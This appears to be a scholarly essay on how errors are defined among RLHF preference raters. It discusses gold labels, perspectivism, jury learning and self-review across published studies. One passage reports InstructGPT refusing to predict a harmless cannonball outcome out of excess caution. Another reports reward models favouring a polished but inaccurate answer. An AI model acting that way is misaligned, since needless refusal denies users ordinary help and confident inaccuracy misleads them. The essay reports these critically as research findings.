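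The model correctly predicted which of two replies a rater preferred 68.3% of the time, both before and after the method was applied. Raj proves that this rate can't change as long as every slope is positive, because each rater's predicted ratings then put the replies in the same order as the shared reward model. If that model scores A, the confident headache reply, above B, the method will predict that even the three people who chose B prefer A, though the predicted ratings will better match how they use the scale. The method doesn't account for the possibility that raters want different things.

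### Where there is a fact to get right

Reliability weighting is easiest to justify when the answer to a question does not depend on the raters. Suppose ten people read a piece of code and judge whether it will crash when given an empty list. If seven say it won't and three more accurate readers say it will, siding with the three makes sense. If the accuracies are known and the errors are independent, weighting the labels by accuracy will be right at least as often as any other way of combining them. A developer can also run the code on a sample of cases to check the estimated accuracies, rule out the mirror-image solution, and discover misconceptions that most of the raters share. Huang and colleagues concede, however, that preference tasks rarely have a single correct response.

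Some labels in preference data can also be given less weight under any standard of correctness. A person who clicks at random has expressed no view, so giving those clicks less weight overrules nobody. But a low reliability score may also belong to someone with unusual but consistent values. Testing whether raters repeat their own choices could help distinguish such a person from someone clicking at random. A low score may also belong to someone who has labeled very little, which is how Huang and colleagues explain the lowest scores in MultiPref.

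Many questions are partly factual. The survey by Ibrahim and colleagues lists medical diagnosis, along with sentiment and art, as an area where an objective truth does not always exist, but a doctor can check whether the short headache reply leaves out a symptom that calls for urgent care. Some raters will be better than others at noticing the omission. Whether the warning is worth the extra reading is a different question. A developer could ask the two questions separately and weight raters by reliability only on the first. A single label for "better" mixes them, so a rater who knows a lot of medicine would also get extra influence over how much caution everyone should want.

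## Checking raters against the designers' own answers

Designers who estimate reliability from agreement alone have to assume which group of raters is right. They can avoid that assumption by labeling a small set of items themselves, giving the same items to every rater, and scoring raters by how often they match the designers' answers. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes this as a common practice in which these answers, or gold labels, serve as "a source of truth" and raters have an incentive to move toward them. As with estimated reliability, a low score may reflect carelessness or different values.

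### Two pipelines from 2022

When Ouyang and colleagues hired raters for InstructGPT, OpenAI's early instruction-following model, they tested candidates partly on agreement with the researchers. Candidates flagged sensitive text and ranked replies, and the researchers compared the results with their own labels. Candidates also wrote replies to delicate prompts, which the researchers scored, and said which topics or cultural groups they felt able to judge. The researchers made the final choice subjectively, using soft cutoffs of 75% agreement and a writing score of 6 out of 7.

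The team acknowledged that the model was aligned partly to "our preferences, as the researchers designing this study", because they wrote the instructions and answered raters' questions about hard cases. They didn't claim that the researchers, the raters or OpenAI's customers were the right source of preferences.

But in an earlier OpenAI project on summaries, which Ouyang and colleagues cite for comparison, researchers agreed with one another only about 73% of the time. At that rate, a typical researcher checked against a colleague would have narrowly missed the 75% cutoff. The comparison is rough because the tasks differed, but a rater's score may depend on which designer wrote the gold labels.

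Screening didn't obviously make raters agree with each other more, either. Screened raters agreed 72.6% of the time, and a separate group who hadn't taken the screening test agreed 77.3% of the time. Measuring agreement couldn't have caught most individual errors anyway, because most comparisons had only one rater, to save money.

The designers' standard also changed during the project. Raters put helpfulness first when labeling the training data, but put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. A label that favored a helpful but slightly misleading reply could therefore be correct in the training data but an error in the evaluations.

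Even raters who follow instructions can miss what the designers want. When asked what happens if someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT replied that nobody could accurately predict the outcome. The researchers thought this was far too cautious and suspected the cause was their own instruction to reward humility. If they were right, the raters' labels followed the written instructions but favored more caution than the designers wanted.

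At Anthropic, Bai and colleagues mostly let crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" "as they see fit". They looked at the roughly 20 most prolific workers, who had produced about 80% of the data, and kept those whose conversations with the model were sophisticated and varied. They guessed that people who wrote well would also judge well. They banned a few workers for very poor data, but didn't filter anyone by agreement. They later compared about 320 of the workers' labels with their own and found only about 63% agreement, though they suspected that the sample was poor.

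They did not use gold labels because each worker held a different conversation and the models kept changing, so there was no fixed set of items to give everyone. They tried having workers review each other's choices, but workers who discussed harder topics often got lower agreement scores. Filtering by those scores would have penalized some of the most ambitious workers.

The crowdworkers had detailed instructions that partly defined "helpful". These told them never to reward invented facts, and said that on important or sensitive questions the assistant should be "even more humble" and suggest expert advice. A worker who followed these instructions would probably choose B, the hedged headache reply.

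Bai and colleagues also used researchers' own answers to test their reward models. Their "independent standard" was a set of comparisons that Anthropic researchers had prepared earlier. The reward models chose the designated better reply 86% of the time. In one failure, they strongly preferred a polished but inaccurate account of US presidential elections to a reply that admitted ignorance. Crowdworkers often preferred replies containing web links that didn't work. The researchers could identify this mistake without relying on their own taste, because whether a link works doesn't depend on what anyone prefers.

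### What developers disclose now

Developers have since published much less about how they check raters. Chalkidis (2025), in *Decoding Alignment*, reviewed the documentation for six families of language models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Alibaba. Most of the useful detail came from early papers, and Chalkidis found nothing further on how OpenAI selected or trained raters for its models from GPT-4 to GPT-5. For Claude 4, Anthropic said only in general terms that outside platforms manage the workers who compare outputs and do similar tasks. For Llama 2, Meta said it tested whether candidates matched its quality criteria and its guidelines on sensitive topics, but these tests may have applied only to people who wrote example replies.

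*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 companies on what they disclose, including their instructions to data workers. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, and training data was among the most opaque topics. The researchers also changed the questions and added companies, so greater secrecy may not explain the whole drop. Still, outsiders usually can't tell whether a current chatbot's raters had to agree with its designers.

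Academic projects often publish more. In *PrivacyAlign* (2026), which trains AI agents to handle private information, raters must explain every label in writing. A language model flags vague or otherwise poor explanations, and the researchers review raters with many flags. If they confirm that a rater's work is poor, they remove all of that rater's labels. This check doesn't require gold labels, and in principle it would keep a rater who dissents but explains why well. It could also remove someone who judges well but writes badly.

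### Three jobs a rater might have

Whether a rater's answers should match the designers' depends on the rater's role. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) distinguishes three roles. Raters may extend the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time to consider. They may provide evidence, either about facts or about what the public thinks. Or they may hold authority, as representatives whose decisions give the designers a reason to act even when the designers disagree.

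Each role implies a different account of labeling errors.

| Rater's role | What counts as an error | Can gold labels detect it? | Can agreement between raters detect it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extend the designers' judgment | A label the designers would not have given | Yes | Partly, since raters should converge |
| Supply evidence about a fact | A label that gets the fact wrong | Only if the designers know the fact | Partly, unless raters share a mistake |
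| Supply evidence about public opinion | A label that misreports the rater's view or misjudges the public's | Usually not | Usually not, since the public may be divided |
| Exercise authority | A slip, or an answer outside any reasonable reading of the question | Not beyond obvious slips | No |

If raters extend the designers' judgment, Coyne thinks designers have no reason not to overrule a label they think is wrong. If raters supply evidence, their disagreement gives the designers some reason to reconsider. Coyne compares raters who have authority to a "mini-legislature", and argues that they need to be a random or representative sample of the population and that the designers probably need to consent to being bound by them. Few rating projects meet those conditions, though Coyne finds the idea of raters having authority in some research, including jury learning, in which a developer chooses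 whose labels should count.

Coyne recommends against both gold labels and agreement checks when raters report public opinion or exercise authority. This seems too strong for public opinion. A rater who is asked "Would most people find this offensive?" is making a prediction, and a survey could provide a gold label. The advice makes more sense when raters give their own views and the designers treat them as a sample, because a rater with an unusual view is then part of the result.

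Some checks are also compatible with every role. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank, 2025) reserves the term "annotation error" for labels given for invalid reasons, such as carelessness, misunderstood instructions or a faulty interface. A few very easy gold items can catch careless raters without testing whether they share the designers' values, if the items are easy for everyone.

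### When the roles conflict

Coyne describes three ways a pipeline can go wrong by mixing these roles. One is self-defeat, in which parts of the pipeline work against each other. For example, a developer who wants to learn community standards shouldn't remove raters for disagreeing with the designers. Coyne sees a minor case in Anthropic's project, where researchers relied on workers' own judgment but also discussed difficult cases with them on Slack. These discussions may have been necessary to run the project, but they made the workers' labels less independent.

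Another problem is fragmentation, where raters each choose their own role because the instructions don't make it clear. Coyne's example is InstructGPT's instruction to make sure that outputs are "helpful, truthful, and harmless", which doesn't specify whose idea of harmless counts. The rest of the instructions support the complaint, since they tell raters to follow the user's intention, to consider which output is more likely to harm an end user, and, in borderline cases, to ask which reply they themselves would rather receive. For the headache replies, a rater who dislikes long answers but worries about missed symptoms could choose differently depending on which of these instructions they apply.

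Coyne suggests that fragmentation may partly explain why raters often disagree. That is plausible but untested, and the InstructGPT figures offer little support for it. InstructGPT's raters agreed with each other about as often as OpenAI's researchers had when comparing summaries, which seems a simpler task.

The third is misattribution, in which a developer's public account of its raters doesn't match how it used them. Suppose a company says its chatbot reflects the judgment of independent experts, but it dismissed every expert who disagreed with its staff. If the chatbot then gives harmful advice, the company can appear to share the blame with people who had little influence. Ouyang and colleagues largely avoid this problem by saying whose preferences they used. Bai and colleagues come closer to it with a heading that refers to "alignment with human values", given how few people supplied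 most of the labels. Chalkidis finds that Anthropic kept using similar language for later models. But Bai and colleagues' 2022 paper describes its workers and methods in detail, so a careful reader would not be misled.

### Designers who defer to someone else

Coyne argues that raters usually can't both extend the designers' judgment and supply independent evidence, because these are different targets. The exception is when designers want to defer to the raters. For example, if designers only want a reply about headaches to get patients who need a doctor to see one, they should choose raters who know about headaches rather than raters who are good at guessing what the designers think.

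A gold label is then only the designers' best estimate, and it can be wrong by their own standard. If they chose B and later learn that patients who read A are more likely to get the care they need, they should change the gold label. The raters who chose A were already right when the designers marked them wrong.

Designers can also defer to the public. If they want whatever tone most users prefer, their own taste is irrelevant, and a survey could show that their gold label is wrong. The standard is still approval, but by users rather than designers.

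When designers choose the facts or the public's view as the standard, their own opinion of a reply does not determine whether it meets that standard. One test of whether they are deferring to the standard is whether they would change a gold label after learning that it was factually wrong or that the public disagreed with it. If they would keep the label anyway, they are using raters to apply their own preferences to more replies.

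Deference also casts doubt on one of Coyne's examples of self-defeat. Coyne objects that InstructGPT's researchers wanted raters to reflect the researchers' preferences, yet asked candidates how well they could recognize speech that is sensitive for different groups. But the researchers said they wanted raters who were sensitive to the preferences of different demographic groups. People who want a chatbot to avoid insulting groups they know little about can hire raters who know more without contradicting themselves. The agreement test fits that aim less well, because a candidate who recognized an insult the researchers had missed would have lost marks for it.

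### The ten raters and a gold label of B

Suppose the designers set B as the gold label for the headache question. Seven of the ten raters then fail the item. If the raters' job is to extend the designers' judgment, and the designers want B, those seven labels are errors, however carefully the raters chose.

If the raters' votes are evidence about which reply is medically safer, the vote should also affect the designers' confidence in B. Suppose that before the vote the designers are 80% sure of B, and that each rater is right 60% of the time, independently of the others. A 7–3 vote for A is then about five times as likely if A is the safer reply than if B is, so the designers should raise their probability that A is safer from 20% to 56%. A pipeline that uses the gold label only to grade the raters would not make this correction.

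If the designers treat the raters as a sample of the public, they have found that 70% of a very small sample prefer A, and none of the labels has to be wrong. If the raters have authority and decide by majority vote, A wins. Designers who then impose B have overruled the raters without showing that any of them made a mistake.

Screening can have a larger effect than marking seven labels wrong. In the earlier example, seven raters want brevity, three want caution, and the groups agree on 60 of 100 pairs. If the designers also want caution and write all 100 gold labels accordingly, the cautious raters score 100% and the others score 60%, so a 75% cutoff removes all seven. Average agreement between two raters rises from 81% to 100%, although nobody has become more accurate, and the headache vote becomes 3–0 for B. If the designers had wanted brevity, the same procedure would have removed the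 other three raters and produced a 7–0 vote for A, again with perfect agreement.

Agreement measured after such screening is therefore poor evidence that the remaining raters are right. Later users of the dataset may not know that anyone disagreed, because it excludes the labels of raters who failed the screening.

Coyne's main recommendation is to split up the question and choose a role for raters in each part. Whether a medication dose is correct is a factual question that calls for evidence. For a chatbot's tone, developers may reasonably use raters to extend their own preferences, since they own the product and are responsible for it. Politically controversial questions may call for representatives with authority.

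For the headache replies, someone would still have to decide how much extra reading a warning is worth. Coyne acknowledges that splitting the question doesn't settle this, and that designers must again choose whether to decide it themselves, look for evidence, or give others the authority to decide.

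## Keeping disagreement instead of resolving it

Designers who don't want to decide how much extra reading a warning is worth can leave the question open and keep the raters' differing labels, a practice researchers call perspectivism. If seven raters prefer one headache reply and three prefer the other, nobody has to be wrong. Perspectivism still seems to need a standard of correctness, because perspectivists also discard some labels and need a reason for discarding those and not others.

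### Weak and strong perspectivism

*Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing* (Basile, Cabitza and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes weak from strong perspectivism. In weak perspectivism, developers consult many raters and then settle on one answer for each item. In strong perspectivism, they keep the differing labels while they train or test the model.

The weak version of perspectivism is easy to satisfy. A panel of doctors who discuss a scan and agree on a diagnosis would qualify, and so would a vote weighted by each rater's estimated reliability. A developer who uses the Dawid–Skene model to overrule seven of ten raters is therefore a weak perspectivist.

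Other researchers distinguish weak from strong perspectivism differently. *Structured Disagreement in Health-Literacy Annotation* (2026) requires even weak perspectivists to preserve the separate labels. Khurana, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!*, reserve "strong" for systems whose output also reflects several perspectives.

That last requirement matters for RLHF. According to Basile and colleagues, the easiest way to be a strong perspectivist is to repeat each item in the training data once for every label it received. Training a reward model on all ten headache labels already does this, and the model retains the disagreement. But a chatbot trained to maximize that model's score will still give every user A, the short reply.

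Basile and colleagues extend perspectivism beyond matters of taste. They cite low agreement among doctors, measured by kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.25 for grading ovarian cancer slides and 0.29 for detecting restricted blood flow from recordings of brain activity. For such cases, they suggest developers may need to weight the labels to find the most reliable ones. The choice between the weak and strong versions then depends partly on whether the question has a correct answer. Agreement rates can't show whether it does, because pathologists may disagree about a slide as much as readers disagree about a joke.

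### From noise to an end in itself

Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, proposed the term "human label variation" for plausible differences between labels. Plank preferred "variation" to "disagreement" because "disagreement" implies that the labels can't all be right, when sometimes they can. For example, if someone is asked whether everything is OK and replies that they are just mad at their agent, raters can reasonably label the reply yes or no. Errors, by contrast, come from causes such as lapses of attention. Applying the definition requires judging which differences are plausible, and Plank called for more theoretical work on what separates an error from a hard case.

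Much of Plank's argument is practical. Dropping items that raters disagree on wastes data and can produce worse models, while keeping the disagreement might let a model learn more from fewer examples. Experiments can test these claims, and this part of the argument would fail if keeping disagreement never helped.

Xu and colleagues define annotation errors as labels given for invalid reasons. In their account, researchers first treated variation in labels as noise and then as a signal that improves performance. They argue that researchers should now treat it as an end in itself (*Selbstzweck*), because it embodies the plurality of human values. They accept that this will cost more and that some situations require a single decision. For those situations, they suggest following courts, which issue one binding ruling but record the dissenting opinions.

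This is a value judgment, which no set of labels could establish. The labels can show that three raters in ten prefer B, the hedged headache reply, but not that their preference should influence how a chatbot behaves. Xu and colleagues combine an empirical claim with a value judgment when they write that human label variation "cannot and should not be eliminated". The "cannot" is the empirical claim, and detailed instructions can in fact remove much of the variation from the labels, though probably not from people's opinions.

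One argument for keeping disagreement is that language models can influence people's decisions and political beliefs, so a model that reduces its raters' differing views to one might affect a whole society. Someone could find this convincing for political questions and still want a single answer about the dose of a drug.

The argument for keeping disagreement also applies only to legitimate variation, since misclicks aren't worth preserving. Xu and colleagues cite Zhang and colleagues as showing that under 25% of disagreements in two preference datasets are pure annotation error. But that figure seems to come from the category for faults in the replies, not from a count of raters' mistakes.

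### Distributions, individual raters and juries

Developers can keep disagreement most simply by training a model to predict the distribution of labels. If p is the predicted chance that a rater picks A, the quantity to minimize for the headache replies is

−0.7 ln p − 0.3 ln(1 − p)

This loss is smallest at p = 0.7. If the developer had first replaced the ten labels with the majority's choice, only −ln p would remain, and training would push p toward 1.

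A distribution of labels doesn't show which rater gave which label. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of more than 110 works, describes two ways to model raters individually. In one, a shared network reads the text, and a separate output layer for each rater predicts that rater's label. This becomes impractical with thousands of raters who each label only a few items. The other represents each rater by a list of numbers, called an embedding, which the model learns during training and combines with its representation of the text. The model can then use what it learns about one rater to predict the labels of similar raters.

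In *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) built a system of this second kind that lets designers choose whose predicted views count. A designer specifies characteristics such as gender, race or political affiliation for the seats on a jury, which usually has 12. The system draws matching raters at random from the dataset, predicts how each would judge a new item, and combines their predictions into a verdict. It repeats this with many juries of the same composition and reports the median verdict.

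The team trained the system on 107,620 social media comments, each rated for toxicity from 0 to 4 by five people from a pool of 17,280. They then asked moderators of online communities to compose juries, and analyzed 16 of those juries. On average, the share of non-White members in these juries was 2.9 times the share among the dataset's raters, and the share of non-binary members was 31.5 times as high. The juries' verdicts differed from those of a standard classifier on 13.6% of comments, which tended to be more divisive.

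Some of that 13.6% may be due to the jury system's greater accuracy rather than to who sat on the juries. Even when jurors were drawn in the same proportions as the dataset, the system's average error in predicting a group's mean rating was 0.27 points, compared with 0.41 for the standard classifier. A fairer test of the effect of jury composition would have compared the moderators' juries with juries that matched the dataset, using the same model for both.

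For the headache replies, suppose that everyone who has had a serious illness picks B and everyone else picks A. A 12-person jury then chooses A if five of its members have had a serious illness, and B if seven have. No juror has made an error in either case. The minority is outvoted, and the designer determined which side that would be by assigning the seats.

Gordon and colleagues warn that a designer who picks racist jurors will get a racist model, and they recommend publishing a jury's composition so that people can challenge it. They also point out that ordinary pipelines have an implicit jury made up of whoever labeled the data, which in their dataset was 74% White. That is a good argument for choosing a jury openly, but it doesn't establish which jury is right. Fairness research hasn't answered that question either. Xu and Jurgens find that most fairness evaluations of such models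 are descriptive rather than normative.

### Which raters the models predict well

Keeping a rater's labels doesn't guarantee that a model will represent that rater well. In *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?*, Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues (2026) trained 15 algorithms on 46 English-language datasets and tested how accurately each predicted individual raters' held-out labels.

They gave every rater a disagreement score, which is the average share of other raters who labeled the same text differently. If three of the four other raters chose a different label, the score for that text is 0.75. They measured prediction error as the squared error divided by the square of the rating scale's range. They then fitted a regression:

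error = baseline + β_D × disagreement + β_S × sparsity + γ × test labels

Each pairing of dataset and algorithm has its own baseline, so the regression compares raters only with others in the same dataset. Sparsity is the share of texts that the rater left unlabeled, and the last term adjusts for how many labels the rater had in the test data. All three measures are in standard deviations.

The estimate for β_D was 0.025, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.016 to 0.033. On a 100-point scale, this means the squared error is about 250 higher for a rater who disagrees one standard deviation more than average, enough to raise a typical error of 25 points to about 30. The estimate for β_S was 0.001 and was not statistically significant. Contrary to the researchers' expectation, people who had labeled fewer texts were not clearly harder to predict.

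Lowmanstone and colleagues conclude that current methods tend to favor people with popular opinions. Some of the algorithms in their study predict little more than averages, which suits people who agree with the average, but the result barely changed when the team left out any one family of algorithms.

They may be right, but someone who clicks at random will also have a high disagreement score. The study assumes that the datasets' creators made sure the labels reflect what raters really thought. If they did this well, the 0.025 mostly measures neglect of unusual opinions; otherwise, some of it measures noise that no model should be expected to predict.

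### Where perspectivists draw the line

Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues (2024), in *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift*, observe that perspectivists usually don't state the limits of acceptable disagreement. A rater might reasonably label a painting of a bird "painting" or "bird", but not "cat". The limits are much harder to set for hate speech. Fleisig and colleagues recommend that researchers state any limits they impose and explain why they discard data.

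They also warn against using distance from the average to find bad raters. A rater whose labels are far from the group's mean is statistically biased, but may know more than the others about the community under discussion, in which case the group may be the prejudiced one. They prefer to screen out spam with qualification tasks or very easy control items, though someone still has to decide which items are easy enough.

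Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, argue that whether disagreement counts as error depends on what the designers asked raters to do. In descriptive labeling, raters report their own beliefs. In prescriptive labeling, they apply a belief that the designers wrote into guidelines, such as a platform's content policy.

The team asked three groups of 20 people to label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not.

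| Group | What raters received | Average agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | A question about what they personally felt | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Prescriptive | A question about criteria for hate speech, with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Control | The prescriptive question with only a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

The guidelines produced much more agreement, but the experiment gives no reason to think that the prescriptive group understood hatred better, because that group was answering a different question. If a rater finds a post hateful but the guidelines don't count it as hateful, marking it "hateful" is correct in the descriptive task and an error in the prescriptive one.

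Errors are easy to define in prescriptive labeling, where the guidelines supply the standard, except in cases the guidelines don't cover. Röttger and colleagues concede that designers have no such standard in descriptive labeling, so a dissenting label could reflect a real difference in belief or be a mistake.

*Unpacking the Eye of the Beholder* (2026), which concerns political judgments, separates disagreement that better task design could resolve from disagreement rooted in raters' identities. The experiment also casts doubt on using this distinction to identify rater error. Designers can resolve disagreement by telling everyone what to answer, so a disagreement can be resolvable even if neither side was mistaken.

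### One right answer for each group

In *NUTMEG*, Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025) try to separate real disagreement from noise statistically. Their method extends models like Dawid and Skene's, which assume one true label for each item, by allowing each item a different true label for each group of raters, such as each age group. It also assumes that every rater has some probability of paying attention. An attentive rater always gives the group's true label, while an inattentive one picks a label according to personal habit, which can match the group's label by chance. The method estimates the groups' labels and the raters' attentiveness together.

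In simulations with a majority of 80% and a minority of 20%, NUTMEG's estimates of each rater's reliability had a correlation of 0.81 with the truth, compared with 0.58 for an older method that assumes one true label for everybody. But small groups need a lot of data. Five labels per item gave 92% accuracy for a minority of 30%, while a minority of 10% would have needed more than 15.

The simulated raters in each group shared one opinion. Real groups seldom do, and Ivey and colleagues acknowledge that they are simplifying. In a footnote, they say they follow convention in calling any departure from the correct label "spam", whether or not the rater meant harm. Under the model, an older rater who sincerely disagrees with other older raters therefore counts as a spammer.

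The choice of groups also changes which labels count as errors. Suppose that among the ten headache raters, the seven under 50 split six to one for A and the three older raters split two to one for B. If all raters are equally reliable, NUTMEG would infer that A is right for the younger group and B for the older, and the one dissenting label in each group would be an error. If the same people were grouped by gender instead, and the women split four to three for A while all three men chose A, then A would be right for both groups and all three labels for B would be errors. Ivey and colleagues ran their model separately for gender, age, race and education, so the same label could be valid in one run and spam in another.

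On real data, training on NUTMEG's labels improved predictions of how polite people found a text, which suggests that groups differed systematically. It made no significant difference for offensiveness. The researchers looked at the examples and concluded that much of the disagreement about offensiveness was individual. For instance, some people are offended by an encouraging remark that contains a swear word, and others are not. Perspectivists want to keep sincere differences like these, but a model with one true label per group cannot represent them.

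### A sincere label based on a false belief

Perspectivists can reply that they discard only labels the rater never meant, such as a slip of the mouse or a random click. Removing these doesn't overrule any rater. If all their exclusions are like this, the rater's own view is the standard of correctness, and perspectivists can keep disagreement without any other standard.

This reply covers only some cases of misread instructions. A rater who thought the task was to mark the *worse* response has given a label that doesn't match their view, and would presumably want it corrected. But if a rater overlooks an instruction to favor caution and picks the response they like, the label does match their view, and it is an error only because the designers wanted something else.

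Disagreement that comes from a false belief is a harder test for this approach. Suppose reply B advises urgent care if the headache comes with fever and a stiff neck, which can be signs of meningitis. One of the raters who chose A believes stiff necks come only from bad posture and considers the warning scaremongering. This rater read both replies carefully, understood the task, and would choose A again next week.

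| Rule for discarding labels | What happens to this label |
|---|---|
| Discard what the rater didn't mean | Kept |
| Require consistency, whatever the rater's stance, as in *Structured Disagreement in Health-Literacy Annotation* | Kept, if the rater is consistent |
| Descriptive labeling (Röttger and colleagues) | Kept as a report of the rater's belief |
| Prescriptive labeling (Röttger and colleagues) | An error if the guidelines favor B |
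| One true label per group (Ivey and colleagues) | Depends on what the rest of the group chose |
| Discard labels based on misinformation (Khurana and colleagues) | An error |

Khurana and colleagues favor models that reflect many perspectives, but in factual matters they list misinformation, misread guidelines and inattention as sources of error. In a similar example from Chew and colleagues, a rater without medical expertise twice marks as false the claim that vitamin D deficiency can increase the risk of fractures. The rater evidently meant both labels, but Chew and colleagues count them as errors when the task has one shared truth.

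A perspectivist could keep the headache label anyway. That makes sense in a survey of what people think of the two replies, but in training data for a medical chatbot, the label lets a mistaken theory about posture influence the advice patients receive. Fleisig and colleagues have a related worry that personalized models could support misinformation a user already believes.

A perspectivist who wants to discard the label needs a standard other than what the rater meant. One candidate is idealized approval, which would justify discarding the label if the rater would switch to B after learning about meningitis. But a rater who dislikes long replies might still choose A after learning about it. The label would then match the rater's informed view, even though the original belief was false.

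Applying a rule against invalid reasons therefore requires knowing why the rater chose a reply and what they would have chosen without that reason. A written explanation can help show why they chose it, but people are less reliable at saying what they would have chosen instead. Xu and colleagues concede that explanations put disagreement in context but don't fully show which labels are errors.

Better information will not settle every case. Khurana and colleagues hold that calls to exclude a group from society are hate speech so overt that they should leave no room for subjective interpretation. Suppose a rater who knows all the relevant facts sincerely marks such a call as not hateful. Most designers would probably want to reject that label, but they couldn't attribute it to a slip or a false belief about the world. They could say that the rater has misunderstood what "hate speech" means.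 But if the rater uses the term as everyone else does and sees nothing wrong with the message, the designers are rejecting the rater's values.

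## Checking raters against their own other judgments

A developer who rejects a sincere label because of the rater's values is overruling the rater. Discarding a label that the rater would take back seems easier to justify. To find such labels, researchers have asked raters to review their own work and checked whether they give the same answer when a question is repeated. Neither method needs a gold label or a majority vote, so the standard of correctness seems to stay within what each rater approves, although someone still has to decide which judgment counts when two of a rater's judgments conflict.

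### Explaining a label, then reviewing it

In *VARIERR NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) built the dataset that Chew and colleagues later reanalyzed. They wanted to separate errors from legitimate human label variation. Four raters, including the paper's first author, read 500 sentence pairs and decided whether the first sentence in each makes the second true, false, or neither. They could choose more than one label, and they wrote a one-sentence explanation for each.

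At least a month later, the same four people judged all 1,933 explanations, including their own, without seeing who had written them. They marked whether each explanation made sense for its label. A label counts as an error if none of the raters who gave it endorses their own explanation for it.

The method catches obvious mistakes. One rater explained a label on a pair about Jesuits in Asia by writing that the speaker does not understand, an explanation probably meant for another pair. All four raters, including the one who wrote it, rejected it.

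In other cases, whether a label counts as an error depends on who judges it. In one pair, the first sentence says that newspaper preprints might cost as little as 5 or 6 cents, and the second says that they can cost as much as $5. One rater marked the second sentence false, because the text says 5 or 6 cents and not $5. This rater later rejected that explanation, perhaps after reading two other explanations that pointed out that the lowest price doesn't determine the highest. But two of the other three raters endorsed it, so the label is an error by the rater's own later judgment but valid according to most of the others.

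The table compares the two tests across the whole dataset. Each distinct label counts once per pair, however many raters gave it. Krippendorff's alpha measures agreement, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Which explanations remain | Explanations | Distinct labels | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of them | 1,933 | 878 | 0.35 |
| Those their authors endorse | 1,712 | 749 | 0.50 |
| Those at least two of three peers endorse | 1,601 | 642 | 0.69 |

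Weber-Genzel and colleagues report that raters themselves identified errors in 188 of the 500 items, while their peers rejected something in 258. These totals probably include every item with a rejected explanation, because only 129 labels count as errors under the stricter definition.

Authors and peers often disagreed about explanations for the label "neither". The author or the peers rejected 153 of these explanations, but the author still stood by 92 of them. Counting those 92 as errors means relying on a majority vote, even though their authors had a chance to reconsider and didn't change their minds.

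Deleting the labels that most peers reject will usually make the raters look more alike, so the rise in agreement to 0.69 is not good evidence that the peers were right. The rise to 0.50 is more interesting because raters did not have to agree with anyone else. Still, they reviewed their own explanations alongside everyone else's, so some may have learned something and others may have gone along with the group.

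A label's popularity only weakly predicts whether the rater who gave it will take it back. An earlier project had collected labels for the same items from 100 crowdworkers each. Of the 100 labels with the least support among those crowdworkers, 35 were errors in the judgment of the raters who gave them. Of the 100 labels with the fewest endorsements from the three peers, 47 were. Both figures are well above the 15 or so expected by chance, but raters did not retract more than half of the labels in either group.

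Self-review also measures how self-critical people are, since a rater who never admits a mistake would be counted as having no errors. In the reanalysis by Chew and colleagues, a rater one standard deviation above average in the tendency to reject their own explanations had about 3.3 times the typical odds of doing so. The equivalent figure for departing from the consensus was about 1.4. Four raters are too few for precise estimates.

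Suppose the ten headache raters went through this procedure, and two of the seven who had chosen A, the short and confident reply, withdrew their explanations. "A is better" would still not count as an error, because the other five stand by theirs. Under this definition, an answer counts as an error only when no rater still defends it, so the definition can miss mistakes by individual raters. This makes sense for a task with several acceptable answers, but a developer who wants to know which raters made mistakes would have to count the two withdrawals separately.

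*EVADE* (2025) again uses a different judge, testing whether language models can detect labeling errors by validating explanations they have generated. A label could fail this test even if the rater who gave it would still defend it.

### Asking the same question twice

Self-review requires raters to come back, but Ghafouri and colleagues searched existing data for people who had happened to judge the same thing more than once. They drew on decades of survey research. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that people's answers to the same political questions at different times were only weakly correlated. Many seemed to be non-attitudes, answers that people with no opinion gave out of politeness.

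A constructed preference is a judgment that a person forms on the spot by weighing real considerations. People may choose one gamble over another and then give the other a higher numerical rating. They may also respond differently to "90% survival" and "10% mortality". Such answers partly reflect what people care about, but they can change with the wording or the day.

The team used software to find similar texts, then counted a pair of ratings as inconsistent if one rater scored two similar items at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. In PRISM, where people score chatbot replies, 136 of 683 similar pairs (20%) were inconsistent. In PluriHarms, where 100 people score how harmful requests are, 240 of 673 (36%) were.

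The PRISM figure overstates the problem. Of the 136 inconsistent pairs, 135 involved the same prompt, but only 65 also involved the same reply. A person who gives different scores to different replies may just like one better. For closer study, the team kept only the 44 cases with the same prompt, reply and chatbot, and sorted them into four types.

| Type | Cases | Why the researchers chose it | Example |
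|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | The exchange gives no basis for a preference | A reply to "Hello" scored 10, 50 and 100 |
| Constructed preference | 14 | There are several reasonable ways to judge the reply | A user asks for a story about food and gets cookbook advice, scored 100 and 50 |
| Measurement artifact | 4 | The rater seems to have misread the reply or the task | A chatbot repeats the user's question word for word, scored 47 and 1 |
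| Genuine but unsettled | 1 | The rater seems to have a real view that is still forming | A chatbot agrees with a user's moral verdict on people who lead insurrections, scored 63 and 85 |

The researchers separated non-attitudes from constructed preferences mostly by judging the content. If they couldn't think of any preference that someone might have about an exchange, they treated a preference as implausible. The scores alone could not have produced this table, because they differed by 36.5 points on average for non-attitudes and 33.1 for constructed preferences.

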